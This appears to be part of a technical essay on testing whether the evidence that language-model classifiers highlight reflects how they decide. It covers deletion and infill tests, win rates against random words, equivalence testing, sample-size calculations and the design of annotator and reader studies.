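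They altered the texts in two ways. Deletion removes every word outside the chosen set. Infill replaces those words with words from other texts in the dataset, avoiding words that hint at a label, so the film example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". These are some of the win rates for words chosen by attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
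| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is unusually large. The median across all 28 combinations of model and task was about three points. But in five of the 28, switching between deletion and infill moved the win rate across 55 per cent, the threshold at which Basu and Chakraborty count a result as evidence of faithfulness.

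With deletion, the win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method, so the chosen words usually did worse than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients, which in some film reviews picked out "a" and missed "gorgeous". However, half of the 18 were within five points of 50 per cent, which is about the margin of error that Basu and Chakraborty report for similar results, so some of these selections may be no worse than chance.

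Raw scores can hide such failures because removing almost any text disturbs a model. Basu and Chakraborty also tested the steps of models' written reasoning, using both their own method and the measures of DeYoung and colleagues. The two methods disagreed in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of these the raw score was good but the win rate against random steps was not. For one Llama model answering common-sense questions, the selected steps had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but beat random steps only 19 per cent of the time.

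Comparison with random text is especially useful when a classifier is used on a new kind of document. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained a classifier on reviews of musical instruments and tested it on reviews of groceries. Random words got a comprehensiveness score of 0.27, while words chosen by attention scored 0.22. Many scores for both random and chosen words were higher on the unfamiliar reviews than on familiar ones, so a higher raw score did not mean that the explanations had improved.

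Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether words that matched human marks beat random words more often. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between overlap with the marks and the win rate was weaker than 0.04 in each of three models. A weak relationship remains possible, because they had about 350 to 490 pairs per model, and samples of that size would often miss a correlation below 0.14. But even with a correlation of 0.14, agreement with annotators would be a very poor substitute for testing the model.

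### Why removing text can mislead

Deletion and infill altered the same words, so the gap between the two win rates comes from how the models respond to the altered text. Neither "gorgeous seductive" nor "gorgeous a seductive an" resembles a real review.

Hase, Xie and Bansal describe an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). Suppose BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of the word "superb", a tester replaces it with the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word. The sentiment training never included that marker, so the model's output for it depends largely on random starting values and other training settings. The importance score is the difference between the model's outputs for "superb" and for the marker, so two copies of the model that learned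 exactly the same thing about "superb" could produce different scores.

The way words are removed also matters, because a method that suits one model can ruin the test for another. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from the same texts in five ways. On short film reviews, BERT was up to 10.5 points more accurate when the missing words were replaced with its hidden-word marker than with zeros. BERT's original training used that marker constantly, but GPT-2 never had one. When Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on 100 short reviews, the win rate was 59.8 per cent when words were deleted and 12.9 per cent when they were replaced with a placeholder for unknown words.

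Hase and colleagues address this problem by including shortened texts in the training data. Each text appears twice with the same label, once in full and once with a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on shortened texts by as much as 22.9 points.

Training on shortened texts also changed the explanation scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues searched random selections of words for the one with the highest comprehensiveness. The best scores averaged 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models also trained on shortened texts. Part of the higher score probably came from the ordinary models' reaction to unfamiliar input. But the other models may also have learned to answer from fewer words, which would lower their scores too.

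Keeping the same label on a shortened text is risky in fact-checking. Hase and colleagues removed words from the document but not from the claim. If the remaining words no longer include the year the bridge opened, a training example still labelled "supported" teaches the classifier to answer without evidence. Changing the label to "not enough information" would avoid this, but somebody would have to check which fragments still contain the answer.

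*F-Fidelity* (2024) describes another remedy of this type, which fine-tunes a model before testing its explanations. Basu and Chakraborty object that the fine-tuned model is no longer the one in use. This is a good objection if an auditor is examining a finished classifier. But a developer who is still building one can avoid this problem by training it on shortened texts from the start and releasing that version.

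For finished models, Basu and Chakraborty recommend altering the text in at least two ways and treating any disagreement between the results as uncertainty about the explanation. Altering the text should be easier with sentences than with single words, since a tester can replace removed sentences with ones from other documents and keep the text grammatical. Editing a fact avoids most of the problem of unnatural text, since "The bridge opened to traffic in 1934" is as natural as the original sentence if the new year is believable.

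The tester must also record the classifier's own verdict after an edit. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, instead trained an auxiliary classifier on GPT-2's internal values at the words of the evidence. When they replaced the evidence for a Wikipedia claim but left the claim unchanged, the auxiliary classifier's output matched the new evidence about 46 per cent of the time and the old label about 23 per cent, which looks like a weak response to evidence.

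But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and the paper lists the evidence before the claim. If the input had the same order, the internal values at the evidence contained no information about the claim, so the auxiliary classifier had little chance of doing well. In a small model trained from scratch, an auxiliary classifier with access to the whole input followed the new evidence 97 per cent of the time.

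### Why a non-significant difference is not a tie

Suppose a classifier judges 59 claims, about as many as Usmanova and colleagues used for each of their tests of Claude. It gets 44 right with learned evidence and 42 with random evidence. On seven claims it is right only with learned evidence, and on five only with random evidence. The difference is not significant (*p* = 0.77), but this does not show that random evidence works just as well.

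The data do not support that conclusion. The classifier's correctness differs between the two conditions on 12 of the 59 claims, or about 20 per cent. Singh shows that when two systems judge the same items, the uncertainty depends on this rate of disagreement and hardly at all on how difficult the items are. If *d* is the rate and *n* the number of items,

standard error = √(*d* / *n*) = √(0.20 / 59) = 0.058

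The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 11 points. Learned evidence led by 3 points in this sample, so its true advantage could be anywhere from −8 to 15 points. The invasive-species test set probably has only about 30 papers, so the interval would be about 16 points either way at the same rate of disagreement.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that reporting a non-significant result as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. It also occurs in research on classifiers that show their evidence. Chrysostomou and Aletras found no significant difference between a select-then-predict model and a full-text model in 9 of 12 tests on new kinds of text, and described the performance as comparable. They also used "comparably" for tests on restaurant and business reviews,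 including one where the scores were 47.2 and 41.0.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to support a claim of equality. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter in practice. If the limit is 3 points, one test must rule out that random evidence is worse by 3 points or more, and another that it is better by 3 points or more. Each test allows a 5 per cent risk of error. Both tests pass exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3 points.

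A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the limit. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 models had significantly different scores in the two languages. None of those differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all were within the researchers' 10-point limit. With too little data, a result may show neither a significant difference nor equivalence, as in the example with 59 claims.

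### How many items the comparison needs

If two systems are truly equal in accuracy, and their correctness differs on 20 per cent of the items, the number of items needed to show equality within 3 points is:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.20 / 0.03² ≈ 1,900

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk of error in each test. The 1.282 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of passing both tests. It corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of failing each test, because the formula splits the 20 per cent chance of failure equally between them.

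Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives about 1,370 items. With that many items, the two tests together have only about 60 per cent power. That sample size is right for a developer who needs only the test of whether the evidence-grounded classifier is at most 3 points less accurate than the label-only model, and who doesn't mind if it is more accurate.

With fewer than about 600 items, the 90 per cent interval is too wide to show that the two systems are within 3 points of each other, even if they score exactly the same. Showing that they are within 2 points takes more items, about 4,300. If one system is really 1 point better, showing that they are within 3 points also takes more, about 3,100. Testing the systems on separate items would raise the number too, to around 3,600 items for each system if both were right 75 per cent of the time.

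The 20 per cent figure is a guess that a pilot study should replace. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals, the median disagreement was 12 per cent. In Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' experiments, revising answers changed whether they were correct on 12 to 16 per cent of questions. Replacing good evidence with random sentences is probably a bigger change than compressing a model or revising an answer.

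The researcher should choose the limit before seeing any results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none used a limit set in advance. If the test set is too small for the chosen limit, the researcher can also report the narrowest limit that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. This narrowest limit equals the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. For the 59 claims, it is about 13 points, so the near tie establishes little.

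These calculations assume that the items are independent. The 2,091 verdicts in the contract test set may not be, because they come from only 123 contracts. A classifier that misreads one contract may get several of the 17 statements about it wrong. The margin of error therefore has to account for correlated errors within each contract, and the study may need more contracts even though the number of verdicts looks large enough.

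### The smallest useful study with annotators and readers

People need to review only a fraction of the 1,900 items. If the evidence-grounded classifier is right about 80 per cent of the time, it will make roughly 380 errors. A researcher can randomly sample 100 of these errors and 100 of the correct verdicts.

Two annotators would independently mark the evidence for each of the 200 items, including alternative sets of evidence and any evidence against the verdict, and a third would settle disagreements. One annotator would then edit each document so that the correct verdict changes, and another would confirm the new verdict without seeing the old one. These steps would supply the human-marked and edited evidence for the test plan and show how often the classifier's quotations support its verdicts, with a margin of error of about 10 points each for right and wrong verdicts. Two hundred items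 are too few to establish equality within 3 points, but the edits should produce much larger differences if the classifier uses its evidence.

For the reader study, three groups would see the same verdicts from the same classifier:

- One group sees only the label.
- Another sees the label with the classifier's own evidence.
- The last sees the label with random sentences of the same length from the same document.

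Everyone can open the full document, and the researcher records who does and how long they take. All three groups see verdicts from one classifier because a separate label-only model would make different mistakes, and some might be easier to notice. One group sees random sentences with the verdicts, since people may trust a verdict more just because something accompanies it, as they did with random citations.

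Each reader judges ten right and ten wrong verdicts in random order, without knowing the proportion. The main result is how often readers accept wrong verdicts when they see the classifier's own evidence, compared with when they see only the label. Suppose readers accept about half of the wrong verdicts on average, and their underlying acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Because each reader judges only ten wrong verdicts, chance raises the standard deviation of the measured rates to about 25 points.

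Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups with 80 per cent power would then take about 100 readers in each. Showing that two groups are equal within 0.4 standard deviations, also about 10 points here, takes 108 per group according to Lakens's table. With 108 readers per group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a 10-point benefit if there is one, and of ruling out a difference that large if the groups are equal. Three groups of this size would need 324 people and 6,480 judgements, or 108 hours of work at a minute per judgement.

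Researchers should also report how often each group accepts right verdicts. The half-and-half mixture exaggerates how often the classifier is wrong. To estimate accuracy in normal use, they can weight the two rates by the classifier's real accuracy. For a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time,

readers' accuracy = 0.8 × right verdicts accepted + 0.2 × wrong verdicts rejected

With little extra work, readers could also look at a few of the edited documents after the main task and guess what label the classifier will give each one. Mayne and colleagues' measure of predictability requires knowing how accurate such guesses are without an explanation, and the label-only group's guesses would provide that.
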